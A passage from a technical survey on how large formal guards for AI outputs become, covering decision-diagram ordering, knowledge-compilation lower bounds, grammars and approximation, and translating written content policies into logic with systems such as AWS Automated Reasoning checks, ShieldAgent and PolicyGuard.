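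| dalu | 75 | 898 | 39 s | 772 | 63 s |
| rot | 135 | 9,652 | 2.7 s | 573,369 | 240 s |

The genetic algorithm nearly halved the diagram for c880 but made the one for rot about 59 times as large as sifting did.

Machine learning is another way to choose an order. Researchers tried it in *Learning to Order BDD Variables in Verification* (2011). Miao and colleagues later built a system in which one neural network reads the circuit as a graph and a second predicts an order for its input bits. They trained it to imitate the best orders that older methods had found for altered versions of standard circuits, then used the resulting diagrams to design quantum circuits for 148 functions. In its medium setting, the system reduced the total cost of these circuits by 29% compared with the best older method, in slightly less time.

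This result is weaker evidence about diagram size than it seems, because the cost measure only loosely follows the number of nodes. For dalu, sifting's diagram had 16% more nodes than the genetic algorithm's in the comparison above, but the cost of its quantum circuit was six times as high. Some of the training circuits were also altered versions of test circuits.

### Guards that run during or after generation

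A guard that checks each token before the user sees it must read tokens in the order the model writes them. For the bank's policy, it has to keep the first account number in memory until the second one arrives, so as a DFA it needs at least 2^32 states.

A guard that waits for the finished output can read it in any order, or more than once. Storing the text takes only a few kilobytes, so the main drawback is that the user has to wait. The guard could also hold back only the parts it must compare, such as the instruction and the confirmation, and release the rest immediately.

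The order is then partly fixed and partly free. *SemML 2.0* (2026), a program that constructs controllers from rules in linear temporal logic, has a similar constraint. Its diagrams must test signals from the environment before the controller's own signals. Within each group, the program chooses the order, starting with the signals whose values simplify the formula most.

Reading the output several times helps with some functions, such as the hidden weighted bit, but not with all. Ponzio describes diagrams that may test each bit up to k times, in the same order or a different order each time, and reports that most of these types still need more than polynomial size for multiplication.

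Developers can also change the order in which the model writes. In the consent example from the previous section, which required 2^100 states, the format could put the name before the 100 marks. The guard would then only have to count down to that person's mark, and 103 states would be enough. But the model would have to choose the name before writing the marks, which might make it choose badly more often.

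Diffusion language models fill in many positions at each step and predict each one independently. Suppose the rule requires a decimal number and the model could output either "1." or ".1". It may instead write "..", and checking each position separately would not catch the error, because each period is valid in one of the two numbers.

Dang and Ermon solve this by applying an ordinary left-to-right automaton to the whole sequence at every step. For each position and state, their method calculates how much probability leads to an acceptable ending, then samples only from complete sequences that the automaton accepts. To save time, it first samples the automaton's state in the middle of the text. This makes the two halves independent, so the method can process them in parallel and split each one again in the same way. The number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's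 length. On function-calling tasks with random sampling, the method raised one model's accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0%.

The order in which a diffusion model fills in the text thus does not affect the size of the automaton. In principle, the same calculation could use a decision diagram that reads the text in a better order, because the model's predictions within a step are independent. If the two account numbers were at fixed positions, a diagram with 96 test nodes could replace the automaton with billions of states.

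### Why prose gains less than circuits

The designer of a circuit knows where related bits are, but a particular name or diagnosis can appear anywhere in prose.

If the hospital applies its policy to the words of the message instead of the flags, rearranging the words never changes the verdict, so every order that reads whole words gives a diagram of the same size. In a message of more than 20 words, a diagram for 20 patients must distinguish 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) permitted combinations of names and diagnoses after it reads 20 words. The same number of combinations makes the DFA so large.

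Comparing passages is also harder when their positions vary. Suppose an output contains two blocks of n characters and a number that gives how far the second is shifted relative to the first. The policy forbids the output if any overlapping characters differ. If the shift is known in advance, the diagram can read each pair of overlapping characters together. But an order that does this for one shift separates the characters that must be compared for other shifts.

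Every reading order separates at least n/8 matching pairs for some shift, by Bryant's counting argument for multiplication. The diagram therefore needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes, which is more than 10^30 for blocks of 800 characters.

Structured output is more like a circuit, because the guard can test its bits in any order once a parser has extracted the named fields of a function call and stored each one in a fixed place. *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019) describes a program that chooses an order for named settings in software tests. It puts settings close together if they are close together in the rules, and keeps all the bits of each setting next to each other. This should work well for short fields, such as a country and a currency. But if two long account numbers must match, keeping each number's bits together produces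 a diagram with billions of nodes.

For free text, the diagram can use detector flags as its fixed places. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) uses diagrams whose nodes test computed conditions instead of raw bits, and it improves the order of those conditions with the same kind of swaps as sifting. In the hospital's case, the phrase machine, which has at most 321 states, scans the finished message and sets 40 flags, and a diagram with 42 nodes reads the flags and gives the verdict. Together they enforce the same policy as the DFA with 3.5 billion states.

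Flags can depend on each other, which sometimes allows an even smaller diagram. For example, the string "she" never occurs without "he", so the diagram may give either answer when the flag for "she" is set and the flag for "he" is not. An operation by Coudert and Madre uses this freedom to remove nodes.

The flags must also record everything the policy depends on. If the hospital forbids a diagnosis only when it comes after the patient's name, the detectors must record the order of the words as well as which words occurred.

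## Do richer formal languages avoid the growth?

An ordered diagram can test only single bits, in one fixed order. Other formal languages drop one or both restrictions, which can make a representation exponentially smaller. But some questions about the whole policy, such as how many outputs it forbids, become harder to answer.

Researchers call the study of this trade-off knowledge compilation. Marquis (2015) gives the example of a program that helps customers configure a car. The rules about which parts fit together are the same for every customer, so it is worth translating them once, even if that is slow, into a form that lets the program answer each customer quickly. Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen such forms in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*. They advise system designers to list the operations an application needs and then pick the most compact form that supports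 all of them.

### From read-once diagrams to general circuits

A read-once diagram tests no bit twice on any path, but different paths may test the bits in different orders. Suppose a model fills in a table of access rights for n people and n files. The policy permits the table only if every row is uniform (each person can open all the files or none) or every column is uniform (each file is open to everyone or no one). *Restricted Nondeterministic Read-Once Branching Programs and an Exponential Lower Bound* (Bollig, 2000) shows that ordered diagrams for this function grow exponentially, while a read-once diagram stays polynomial in size. The read-once diagram starts with the first row. If all the entries in that row are equal, it continues row by row. Otherwise, it switches to columns at the first entry that differs from the earlier ones, and it only has to record that entry's position and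 the value the earlier entries shared.

The hidden weighted bit function also has small read-once diagrams, but multiplication doesn't. Computing the middle bit of the product requires on the order of 2^(n/4) nodes, according to *Parity Graph-driven Read-Once Branching Programs and an Exponential Lower Bound* (Bollig, Waack and Woelfel, 2001).

The remaining languages are circuits of AND and OR gates. In the restricted ones, the inputs are bits and negated bits:

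- **DNNF** (decomposable negation normal form) requires that the branches of an AND gate share no bits.
- **d-DNNF** (deterministic DNNF) also requires that no two branches of an OR gate can be true at once.
- **SDD** (sentential decision diagram) is a d-DNNF that follows a fixed tree, which splits the bits into two groups, then splits each group again, and so on. Each OR gate lists conditions on one group, exactly one of which is always true, and attaches to each condition a sub-diagram for the other group. An ordered diagram is the special case in which the first group is always a single bit.
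- **A general circuit** has none of these restrictions.

The restrictions make counting easy. In the hospital policy, a patient's two flags are permitted if the name is absent, or if the name is present and the diagnosis is absent. These cases exclude each other, so we can add their counts, 2 and 1, to get 3. Different patients have different flags, so we can multiply their counts. For 20 patients, the policy permits 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, of the 1.1 trillion possible settings.

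If the cases could overlap, adding would count some settings twice. The work roster from the previous section has this problem. Its two rules need diagrams with different orders, and a DNNF can join those diagrams with a single OR gate, but the result isn't a d-DNNF because a roster can break both rules.

SDDs can branch on a condition about many bits at once, which makes them much smaller than ordered diagrams for some functions. Bova (2016), in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, proved this with the hidden weighted bit function. The SDD puts all n bits in the first group and an unused dummy bit in the second. It gives the answer 1 if "exactly i bits are 1, and bit i is 1", and 0 if "exactly i bits are 1, and bit i is 0". Including the cases of no 1s and only 1s, there are 2n conditions. Checking each one mostly requires counting, so each has an ordered diagram of at most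 n(n+1)/2 test nodes, whatever the order of the bits. The total grows with the cube of n and is at most about a million test nodes for 100 bits.

In all of these languages, checking one output takes time proportional to the size of the representation. The table shows which other questions have polynomial-time algorithms. "Hard" means no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, and 2^Ω(n) means at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0 when n is large enough.

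| Language | Does it forbid any output? | How many does it forbid? | Do two policies agree? | A proved size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered diagram | fast | fast | fast | – |
| Read-once diagram | fast | fast | unknown | hidden weighted bit: polynomial, against 2^Ω(n) for ordered diagrams |
| SDD | fast | fast | fast for the same tree, otherwise unknown | hidden weighted bit: about n³, against 2^Ω(n) for ordered diagrams |
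| d-DNNF | fast | fast | unknown | a rule on n × n tables: about n², against 2^Ω(√n) for read-once diagrams |
| DNNF | fast | hard | hard | exponentially smaller than d-DNNFs for some functions |
| General circuit | hard | hard | hard | some sets of banned word pairs: about n, against 2^Ω(n) for DNNFs |

The rule in the d-DNNF row, also from Bollig's paper, applies to a table that has either an odd number of 1s and a row of only 1s, or an even number of 1s and a column of only 1s. One diagram can check the first case row by row, and another can check the second case column by column. The number of 1s can't be both odd and even, so joining the two diagrams with an OR gate gives a d-DNNF.

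Where the table says "unknown", there are fast randomized tests with a small chance of error. *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) still listed comparing SDDs with different trees as an open problem.

Policies also change, so engineers need to combine and negate representations. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares languages on these operations, assuming that all inputs and outputs use the same order or tree. With ordered diagrams and SDDs, engineers can negate a policy or combine two policies in polynomial time. With d-DNNFs that follow a fixed tree, they can combine two policies this quickly but not negate one, as *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) proves. None of these languages allows engineers to combine an arbitrarily long list of rules in polynomial time, so the growth described for DFAs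 also occurs in all of them.

### Rules that interact in a path or a tree

Some long lists of rules can be combined without the representation growing much. Suppose a model decides which employees may open a confidential file, and the policy permits access only to people whose manager also has access. A director has two managers, each with two assistants. If a manager has access, the policy permits 2 × 2 = 4 settings for the two assistants. Otherwise it permits only one, in which neither assistant has access. Each manager's branch therefore has 4 + 1 = 5 permitted settings if the director has access and one if not, so the policy permits 5 × 5 + 1 = 26 of the 128 possible settings.

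The calculation needs only two numbers per employee, one for each value of that employee's bit. A manager's branch affects the rest of the company only through the manager's own bit, so the method also works for a company with thousands of employees.

Treewidth measures how close a set of rules is to this situation. It is defined using a graph that has a point for each bit and joins two bits if some rule mentions both. Overlapping groups of bits are arranged in a tree so that every bit is in a group, every joined pair shares a group, and the groups containing any given bit form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that size smallest. In the company, each group is an employee and their manager, so the treewidth is 1. Pathwidth is the same measure when the groups must form a line.

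Capelli and colleagues introduce tree decision diagrams, which are more general than ordered diagrams but less general than d-DNNFs. For rules of treewidth k, they prove that such a diagram needs at most 2^k nodes at each point of its tree. This bound holds because the rules that connect one part of the tree to the rest mention only one group of bits, so the rest depends on that part only through the values of those bits. With n bits, the diagram has at most 2n × 4^k connections. For 1,000 bits, this limit is about 2 million when k = 5 and 2 billion when k = 10.

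A very simple compiler can build a small diagram for each rule, add the rules one at a time, and merge equivalent nodes after each step. Removing rules never increases the treewidth, so the intermediate diagrams stay small too. Compilation takes time proportional to the number of rules times the number of bits, multiplied by a factor exponential only in k.

Ordered diagrams can handle path-like rules similarly. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) shows that a circuit of pathwidth k can be represented by a slightly more general kind of ordered diagram, whose size is proportional to the number of bits and exponential only in k. For tree-like rules, an ordered diagram can be larger than a tree decision diagram, but not exponentially larger. Berkholz and Micun proved that a tree decision diagram with n bits and at most w nodes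 at each point has an equivalent ordered diagram of size at most about (√n × w)^(log2(n) + 2). This bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n.

High treewidth doesn't always mean a large diagram. Suppose a policy forbids giving access to more than five of 1,000 people. If it is written as a separate ban on every group of six, the rules connect every pair of people, so the treewidth is 999. But an ordered diagram only has to track how many people have been given access, which takes 5,970 test nodes.

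For some kinds of rules, though, high treewidth forces exponential growth. Amarilli and colleagues consider rules that each require at least one of a few bits to be 1, where each bit appears in only a few rules. Any DNNF for the inputs that satisfy all the rules has size at least 2^Ω(k). Bans on word pairs have this form if each word has a bit that is 1 when the word is absent.

### Why some rule sets have no small DNNF

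*A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2014) proves this for particular sets of pairs. Each of n words is banned with only three others, so there are at most 1.5n rules. The pairs form an expander, a graph in which any group of up to half the words has many partners outside the group. A DNNF for the permitted combinations needs size 2^Ω(n). The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, so it doesn't give a size for a list of 1,000 words, for example.

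A later version of the argument uses rectangles. If we split the words into two parts, a rectangle is a set of combinations in which every allowed choice for the first part goes with every allowed choice for the second. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (2023) explains that a DNNF with s gates gives at most s rectangles, each with a balanced split, that together contain exactly the permitted combinations. This holds because the branches of an AND gate share no bits, so we can replace the part of a combination that one gate handles with any other part that makes the same gate true.

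Communication complexity studies how much two people must tell each other when each sees only part of an input, and it provides lower bounds on the number of rectangles. In the hospital policy, suppose one person sees all the name flags and the other sees all the diagnosis flags. For any set of patients, the policy permits an output that names exactly those patients and gives the diagnoses of all the others. As in the earlier proof about NFAs, no two of these combinations can share a rectangle, because swapping their diagnoses would reveal both the name and the diagnosis of some patient. Twenty patients therefore need at least 2^20 rectangles.

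A DNNF for the hospital avoids this by keeping each patient's flags together. If the forbidden pairs form an expander graph, every balanced split of the words separates many pairs. Within one rectangle, at least one word of each separated pair must never occur, since otherwise the rectangle would include a combination containing both. Only an exponentially small share of the permitted combinations avoids so many words, so covering them all takes exponentially many rectangles.

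This lower bound applies to representations of the permitted combinations. The forbidden combinations have a small DNNF, an OR gate with one branch for each banned pair, which is enough for a guard that checks finished outputs. Constrained decoding requires checking whether a partial output can still become a permitted one, and in general this can't be done efficiently with the DNNF for the forbidden outputs.

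### Rules that no compiled form makes fast

A theorem from the 1990s extends this problem to every possible data structure. Darwiche and Marquis attribute it to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini. In general, rules written in propositional logic can't be compiled into a form that is polynomial in size and also allows a polynomial-time check of whether a partial setting of the bits can still be completed. The theorem relies on an assumption most computer scientists accept, that the polynomial hierarchy (a series of ever larger complexity classes built on NP) doesn't collapse to its second level.

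The reason involves 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three bits to have its specified value. For 100 bits, there are 1,293,600 possible conditions. We can write one policy that contains them all, each with an extra bit that switches it on or off. By setting the switches, we can select any list of conditions, and checking whether a permitted completion exists then solves that instance. We could therefore use one compiled form to solve every instance with 100 bits. If such forms stayed polynomial in size as the number of bits grew, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

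Marquis notes that the result doesn't depend on how long the compilation takes. It also holds for translations that no algorithm can compute. But it is a worst-case result, and a company's particular policy may compile well.

### Grammars and pushdown automata

Unlike diagrams and circuits, which have a fixed number of input bits, grammars describe texts of any length. They also represent nesting much more compactly than DFAs. Suppose a format uses round and square brackets, nested up to 30 deep. A DFA has to record the type of every open bracket, which takes 2^31 − 1 permitted states, or about 2.1 billion. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so it needs only a few states for any depth.

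A grammar can be far smaller than any equivalent DFA. In 1971, Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer proved that, even for grammars that have an equivalent DFA, no computable function of the grammar's size bounds the size of the smallest one.

However, pushdown automata are much harder to combine. Suppose an output lists orders, then invoices, then receipts. One rule requires as many invoices as orders, and another requires as many receipts as invoices. A pushdown automaton can enforce either rule alone by adding a symbol to its stack for each item of one kind and removing a symbol for each item of the next. No pushdown automaton can enforce both, because checking the invoices against the orders removes the symbols it would need to check the receipts.

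A guard can still check a finished output by running two pushdown automata side by side. But no algorithm can determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether any text satisfies both. A constrained decoder that enforces two arbitrary context-free grammars therefore has no general way to avoid dead ends, where no continuation would satisfy both. For two DFAs, the product construction can determine whether any text satisfies both in time proportional to the product of their sizes.

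One pushdown automaton can be combined with any number of DFAs, because only one machine needs a stack. A single grammar can therefore describe the format while DFAs ban phrases, although the numbers of states may still multiply. Rajeev Alur and P. Madhusudan showed in 2004 that several machines can share a stack if each character alone determines, in the same way for all of them, whether they add to the stack, remove from it, or leave it unchanged. This is enough for many rules about nested brackets, but not for the rules about invoices.

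### Accepting some errors

A guard that may make a few mistakes could be much smaller than an exact one. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2020) distinguishes two ways to limit mistakes. A weak approximation gives the wrong verdict on at most a fraction ε of all possible inputs. If a policy forbids one input in a million, a guard that passes everything meets this standard with ε = 0.000001. To exclude such guards, a strong approximation limits the number of wrong verdicts to ε times the number of forbidden inputs.

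Neither weak nor strong approximation always avoids exponential growth. For any ε below one half, some functions need an exponentially large d-DNNF even for a weak approximation. At one half, weak approximation is trivial, because always giving the more common verdict is good enough. De Colnet and Mengel also found functions that forbid so few inputs that allowing every input is a good weak approximation, while every strong approximation needs an exponentially large d-DNNF. These functions pick out the strings that satisfy a certain list of parity checks.

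The proof again uses rectangles. Let F be the number of forbidden inputs, and suppose that forbidden inputs outnumber permitted ones by at most Δ in any balanced rectangle. A guard that passes everything makes F errors, and blocking a rectangle reduces that number by at most Δ. A d-DNNF that makes at most εF errors therefore needs size at least (1 − ε)F/Δ. Allowing F/2 errors only halves the bound for an exact guard, so an exponential bound stays exponential.

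Approximation does help with weighted checklists, where each flag has a weight and the policy forbids an output if the total weight exceeds a limit. Some of these policies need exponentially large ordered diagrams to represent exactly, because different sets of flags can produce exponentially many totals. De Colnet and Mengel point to a 2011 result by Gopalan and colleagues, which implies that these policies have strong approximations by ordered diagrams of size polynomial in n and 1/ε.

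These results treat all inputs as equally likely, but some real outputs are more common than others. A checklist guard that is wrong on few of the 2^n combinations of flags could still be wrong on many of those that occur in practice, and an attacker could look for its mistakes. By contrast, the randomized check for multiplication in an earlier section has a small chance of error on every input, as long as its primes stay secret.

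One can also use approximations without making errors. Kautz and Selman, in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, translate rules into simpler ones that are fast to reason with. Marquis describes the method as producing two versions of the rules, one stricter than the original and one more lenient. A partial output that can be completed under the strict version can also be completed under the original, and one that can't be completed under the lenient version can't be completed under the original either. Only outputs that can be completed under the lenient version but not the strict one need the slow, exact method.

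### Guards that check one output at a time

Most of the lower bounds in this section apply to representations that must support queries about many outputs at once. A guard that only has to check one finished output doesn't need to count violations or find permitted completions, so it can use a general circuit or an ordinary program. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers by the school method needs about 25,000 gates, while an ordered diagram needs at least 70 million nodes for the middle bit of the product alone. A neural network that reads texts of limited length is also a general circuit.

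Proving that a policy needs a large general circuit is much harder. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, but his proof, like the similar count for decision diagrams, doesn't identify a particular function that needs that many. As of 2022, the best lower bound for an explicitly defined function was Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang's, at about 3.1n gates, or only about 25,000 gates for a 1,000-byte output. For decision diagrams that may test any bit any number of times, the best was still Eduard Nechiporuk's 1966 bound of about n²/(log n)².

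Much stronger bounds would settle famous problems. Umans notes in *Karp-Lipton Theorem* that proving the satisfiability problem (SAT) has no polynomial-size circuits would also prove that P ≠ NP. An exponential lower bound for DFAs, ordered diagrams or DNNFs is therefore no evidence that a program for checking single outputs must be large.

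## What happens when a written content policy is translated into logic?

Companies usually first write a content policy in prose, such as a paragraph telling a model not to give medical advice. Translating it into logic produces a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about a text, and a formula that combines the answers with "and", "or" and "unless". The formula is usually small, but many of the predicates have no formal definition, so a person or a language model has to answer them.

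### A rule about dosage advice

Suppose a health website's policy contains this clause: "Do not give individual dosage advice about a prescription medicine, unless the answer repeats the dose on the official label and tells the reader to confirm it with a pharmacist, or the answer deals with an emergency and tells the reader to call an ambulance."

The clause combines six predicates:

- A: the text gives individual dosage advice.
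- P: the medicine needs a prescription.
- L: the dose matches the official label.
- C: the text tells the reader to confirm the dose with a pharmacist.
- E: the text deals with an emergency.
- H: the text tells the reader to call an ambulance.

The policy forbids a text if "A and P and not (L and C) and not (E and H)" is true. As a decision diagram, the clause looks like this:

1. Test A. If the answer is no, the text is permitted. If yes, go to P.
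2. Test P. If no, the text is permitted. If yes, go to L.
3. Test L. If yes, go to C. If no, the first exception fails, so go to E.
4. Test C. If yes, the text is permitted. If no, go to E.
5. Test E. If yes, go to H. If no, the text is forbidden.
6. Test H. If yes, the text is permitted. If no, it is forbidden.

The diagram has six test nodes and two answer nodes. It can't be smaller, because the verdict depends on all six predicates. Even a poor order, such as L, E, A, P, C, H, needs only 14 test nodes.

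A policy with 200 clauses like this one, each with its own predicates, needs 1,200 test nodes. Wherever one clause permits the text, the diagram continues to the first node of the next clause. Clauses that share predicates can make the diagram grow much faster, as the previous sections showed, but a guard can avoid that growth by checking each clause separately.

### Where the difficulty goes

Some of these predicates are easy to formalize. If the website prescribes exact sentences for C and H, a phrase list can detect them. P needs a list of medicine names and a way to tell which medicine a sentence refers to. L needs a database of official doses and a way to recognize that "one 500 mg tablet morning and night" and "1 g a day" are the same amount.

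A is much harder. "The usual adult dose is one tablet a day" is general information, and "at your weight, take two" is individual advice. But "most people in your situation take two" could be either. So could a short story in which a doctor advises a character who has the user's age, weight and symptoms. Whether an output is advice may also depend on the user's question. "Two tablets" is advice if the user asked how many to take, but not if they asked how many the participants in a study took.

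The policy's author could split A into three simpler predicates: the text states an amount, it recommends that amount, and it refers to a particular person. This adds only two nodes to the diagram, but someone still has to decide whether the character in the story counts as a particular person.

Mistakes in the predicates can cause mistakes in the verdict, even if the formula is right. Suppose a language model answers each of the six questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Take a text that gives individual dosage advice about a prescription medicine and meets none of the four conditions in the exceptions. The guard blocks it if the model gets A and P right and doesn't wrongly judge both conditions of either exception to be met. The probability is 0.95² × (1 − 0.05²)², or about 90%, so the guard misses about one in ten such texts.

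### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a system that translates documents into logic, called Automated Reasoning checks. Its main use is to check whether a chatbot's answers agree with a document such as a staff handbook or a refund policy. The system works as follows, according to An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*:

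1. The system splits the document into passages. A language model turns each passage into typed variables and logical rules, and repairs any that have invalid syntax.
2. The system merges variables from different passages if they seem to mean the same thing. It renames variables that have the same name but different meanings.
3. Users can review the result. A program flags unused variables and contradictory rules, and users can read the rules in structured English and run tests.
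4. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. By default, the system reports the answer as ambiguous unless all the translations agree.
5. An SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles numbers, checks the translated answer. It determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on facts that nobody has mentioned.

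AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that lets full-time employees with more than 12 months of service take parental leave. The rule has two yes-or-no variables, for full-time work and eligibility, and a whole number for the months of service. If a full-time employee has worked there for 18 months, the solver can prove that the answer "yes, you are eligible" is correct. AWS stresses that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is. If the months variable's description doesn't explain how to convert years to months, the system may mistranslate "I've been working here for 2 years".

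The solver is most useful when many conditions interact. In an example by An and colleagues, a park charges $50 for entry, with a lower price in the low season, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax, and credit sold at 60 cents per dollar. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted this answer. The solver found that the visitor can get in for $35.34 by first buying $15 of credit.

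### How large these policies get

Amazon Bedrock limits each policy to 500 rules, 200 variables, and 50 custom types with 50 values each (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*), though the file format allows up to 1,500 rules and 600 variables (AWS, *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinition*). A source document can have up to 122,880 tokens, or about 100 pages. AWS's guide for its separate European cloud, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives a much lower limit of 50,000 characters, but users can split a longer document and merge the results.

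An and colleagues also translated a 274-page document into 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 types. That is about three times the number of rules and ten times the number of variables the service allows, but the file is still small.

The number of rules grew steadily with the length of the document, not exponentially. The system keeps the rules as a list and has the solver combine them for each question, so it never builds a large automaton or decision diagram. This makes each check slower. Checks take 5 to 15 seconds on average, partly because of the repeated translations, and AWS warns that the solver may time out on non-linear arithmetic.

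Translating the document produced more variables than rules. A longer policy therefore gives the language models more possible facts to look for in each answer and the solver more rules to apply.

### What "up to 99%" means

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the system's general release. AWS's later post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, adds that the 99% applies to "unambiguous translations". An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. This differs from accuracy in the usual sense, because a system that never approved anything would score 100%.

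They tested the system on 563 pairs of questions and answers, three times each, with rules that nobody had reviewed. This gave 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about answers that were wrong, incomplete or impossible to confirm from the document. They compared it with other methods, including a language model that judges the answers directly:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) |
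|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 |

The 10 wrong approvals are 0.6% of all 1,689 decisions, which gives the 99.4%, but they are 5.6% of the 179 approvals. The system also approved only 15% of the correct answers. A guard that passed only approved answers would be close to sound, in the sense of the first section, but far from permissive.

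The judge with extended thinking approved more than three times as many correct answers as the strictest version of Amazon's system, and 93% of its approvals were right, compared with 94% for Amazon's. The test shows that Amazon's system is more cautious, but it's weak evidence that the system is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

An and colleagues argue that caution is worth its drawbacks in regulated industries, because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

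Human review of the rules also helps. For an airline's refund policy, it raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. The review took several hours. The reviewers had access to about two-thirds of the test questions, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

In June 2026, Amazon automated part of this work with two procedures, described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). One looks for changes that would make a policy pass the user's tests, and the other rewrites descriptions of variables and types that often lead to ambiguous translations. The user must approve each change. A policy can have at most 100 tests, but 200 yes-or-no variables have about 10^60 combinations, so a policy can pass every test and still be wrong in many untested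 cases.

### ShieldAgent

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applied a similar method to AI agents that use websites. The language model GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as the handbook of the software firm GitLab and writes them in linear temporal logic. It then splits up vague rules and merges duplicates. Before the agent acts, the system finds the rules for that action and uses language models and other tools to decide which predicates are true.

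Chen and colleagues give each rule a learned weight, and the system blocks an action if the weighted rules count too strongly against it. They do this because some rules may be inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly could block too many permitted actions. The weights make the system more tolerant of inaccurate rules, but they also mean that breaking a rule doesn't always lead to a block.

The test used 3,110 recorded runs, half of which broke at least one policy, and 1,080 rules in total. The system identified 90.1% of the broken rules and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the safe runs. GPT-4o identified only 31.5% of the broken rules when given the whole policy at once, and raised false alarms on about 7% of the safe runs. When GPT-4o checked the rules one at a time, it identified about 72%, but false alarms rose to about 17% because a single mistaken violation was enough to flag a run.

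Some translated rules are barely more formal than the original text. One GitLab policy forbids creating or sharing illegal content, and the system translates it as "is_illegal_content IMPLIES NOT create_content". The formula has two predicates, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether the first is true.

### Three sources of error

A translated policy can fail because its rules are wrong. Amazon's system made a typical mistake with the airline's refund policy. Under that policy, passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later passage lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The system turned both passages into rules but didn't link the exceptions to the general rule, so these passengers were both eligible and ineligible for a refund.

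The solver detected this contradiction, but it can't detect a missing predicate. In an example from AWS, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may approve the statement, although it will probably list the word "fake" among the parts it couldn't translate. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates rules into a form of linear temporal logic, found that missing predicates were the main obstacle to formalizing driving law.

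Formal checks can catch only some of these mistakes. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a parser to find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, but it relies on a language model to check whether the rules mean the same thing as the original instructions.

Even if the rules are right, the language model may assign the wrong values to the predicates. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tested the same translated rules with four language models. On questions about airline baggage fees, the strongest model got every answer right and the smallest got 61% right. Since the rules were identical, the difference must come from how well the models assigned these values. On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31%, which suggests that the translated rules were incomplete or wrong.

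The third source of error is that the original text may be ambiguous. The airline's policy offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it's unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. Such ambiguities are common even in data used to test translation systems. *NeuroSTAR* removed 48% of the examples in its benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

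If two reviewers interpret a policy differently, no guard can always agree with both. When they disagree on 10% of outputs, the guard must contradict one of them on each of those, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 95%. A more precise formula doesn't change this limit. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide which reading is right.

A correct translation can also miss what a text implies. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that people often draw conclusions that don't follow logically from a statement. For example, if nobody in a trial had side effects, "some patients had no side effects" is true, but most readers would conclude that other patients had them. They suggest using language models to look for such misleading statements after the logical check.

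### When logic helps

The best evidence for translating policies into logic is that it makes decisions more consistent. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) translated 95 guidelines on confidentiality agreements into logical rules and yes-or-no questions. A language model, GPT-4.1, answers the questions about a contract, and a solver applies the rules. On 475 decisions about five contracts, the system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% when GPT-4.1 decided directly from the guideline and the contract. 97% of the system's decisions were the same in all ten runs.

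The system is also easier to audit, because each decision comes with the rule, the answers and the passages that led to it. If a decision is wrong, a reviewer can see whether to correct the rule or one of the questions.

Most of the contract terms complied with the guidelines, so a system that approved every term would have been right 86.5% of the time. When GPT-4.1 received the original guideline together with a more explicit version of it, but no formal rules, its accuracy rose to 84.4%, so about half of the improvement came from clearer writing rather than logic.

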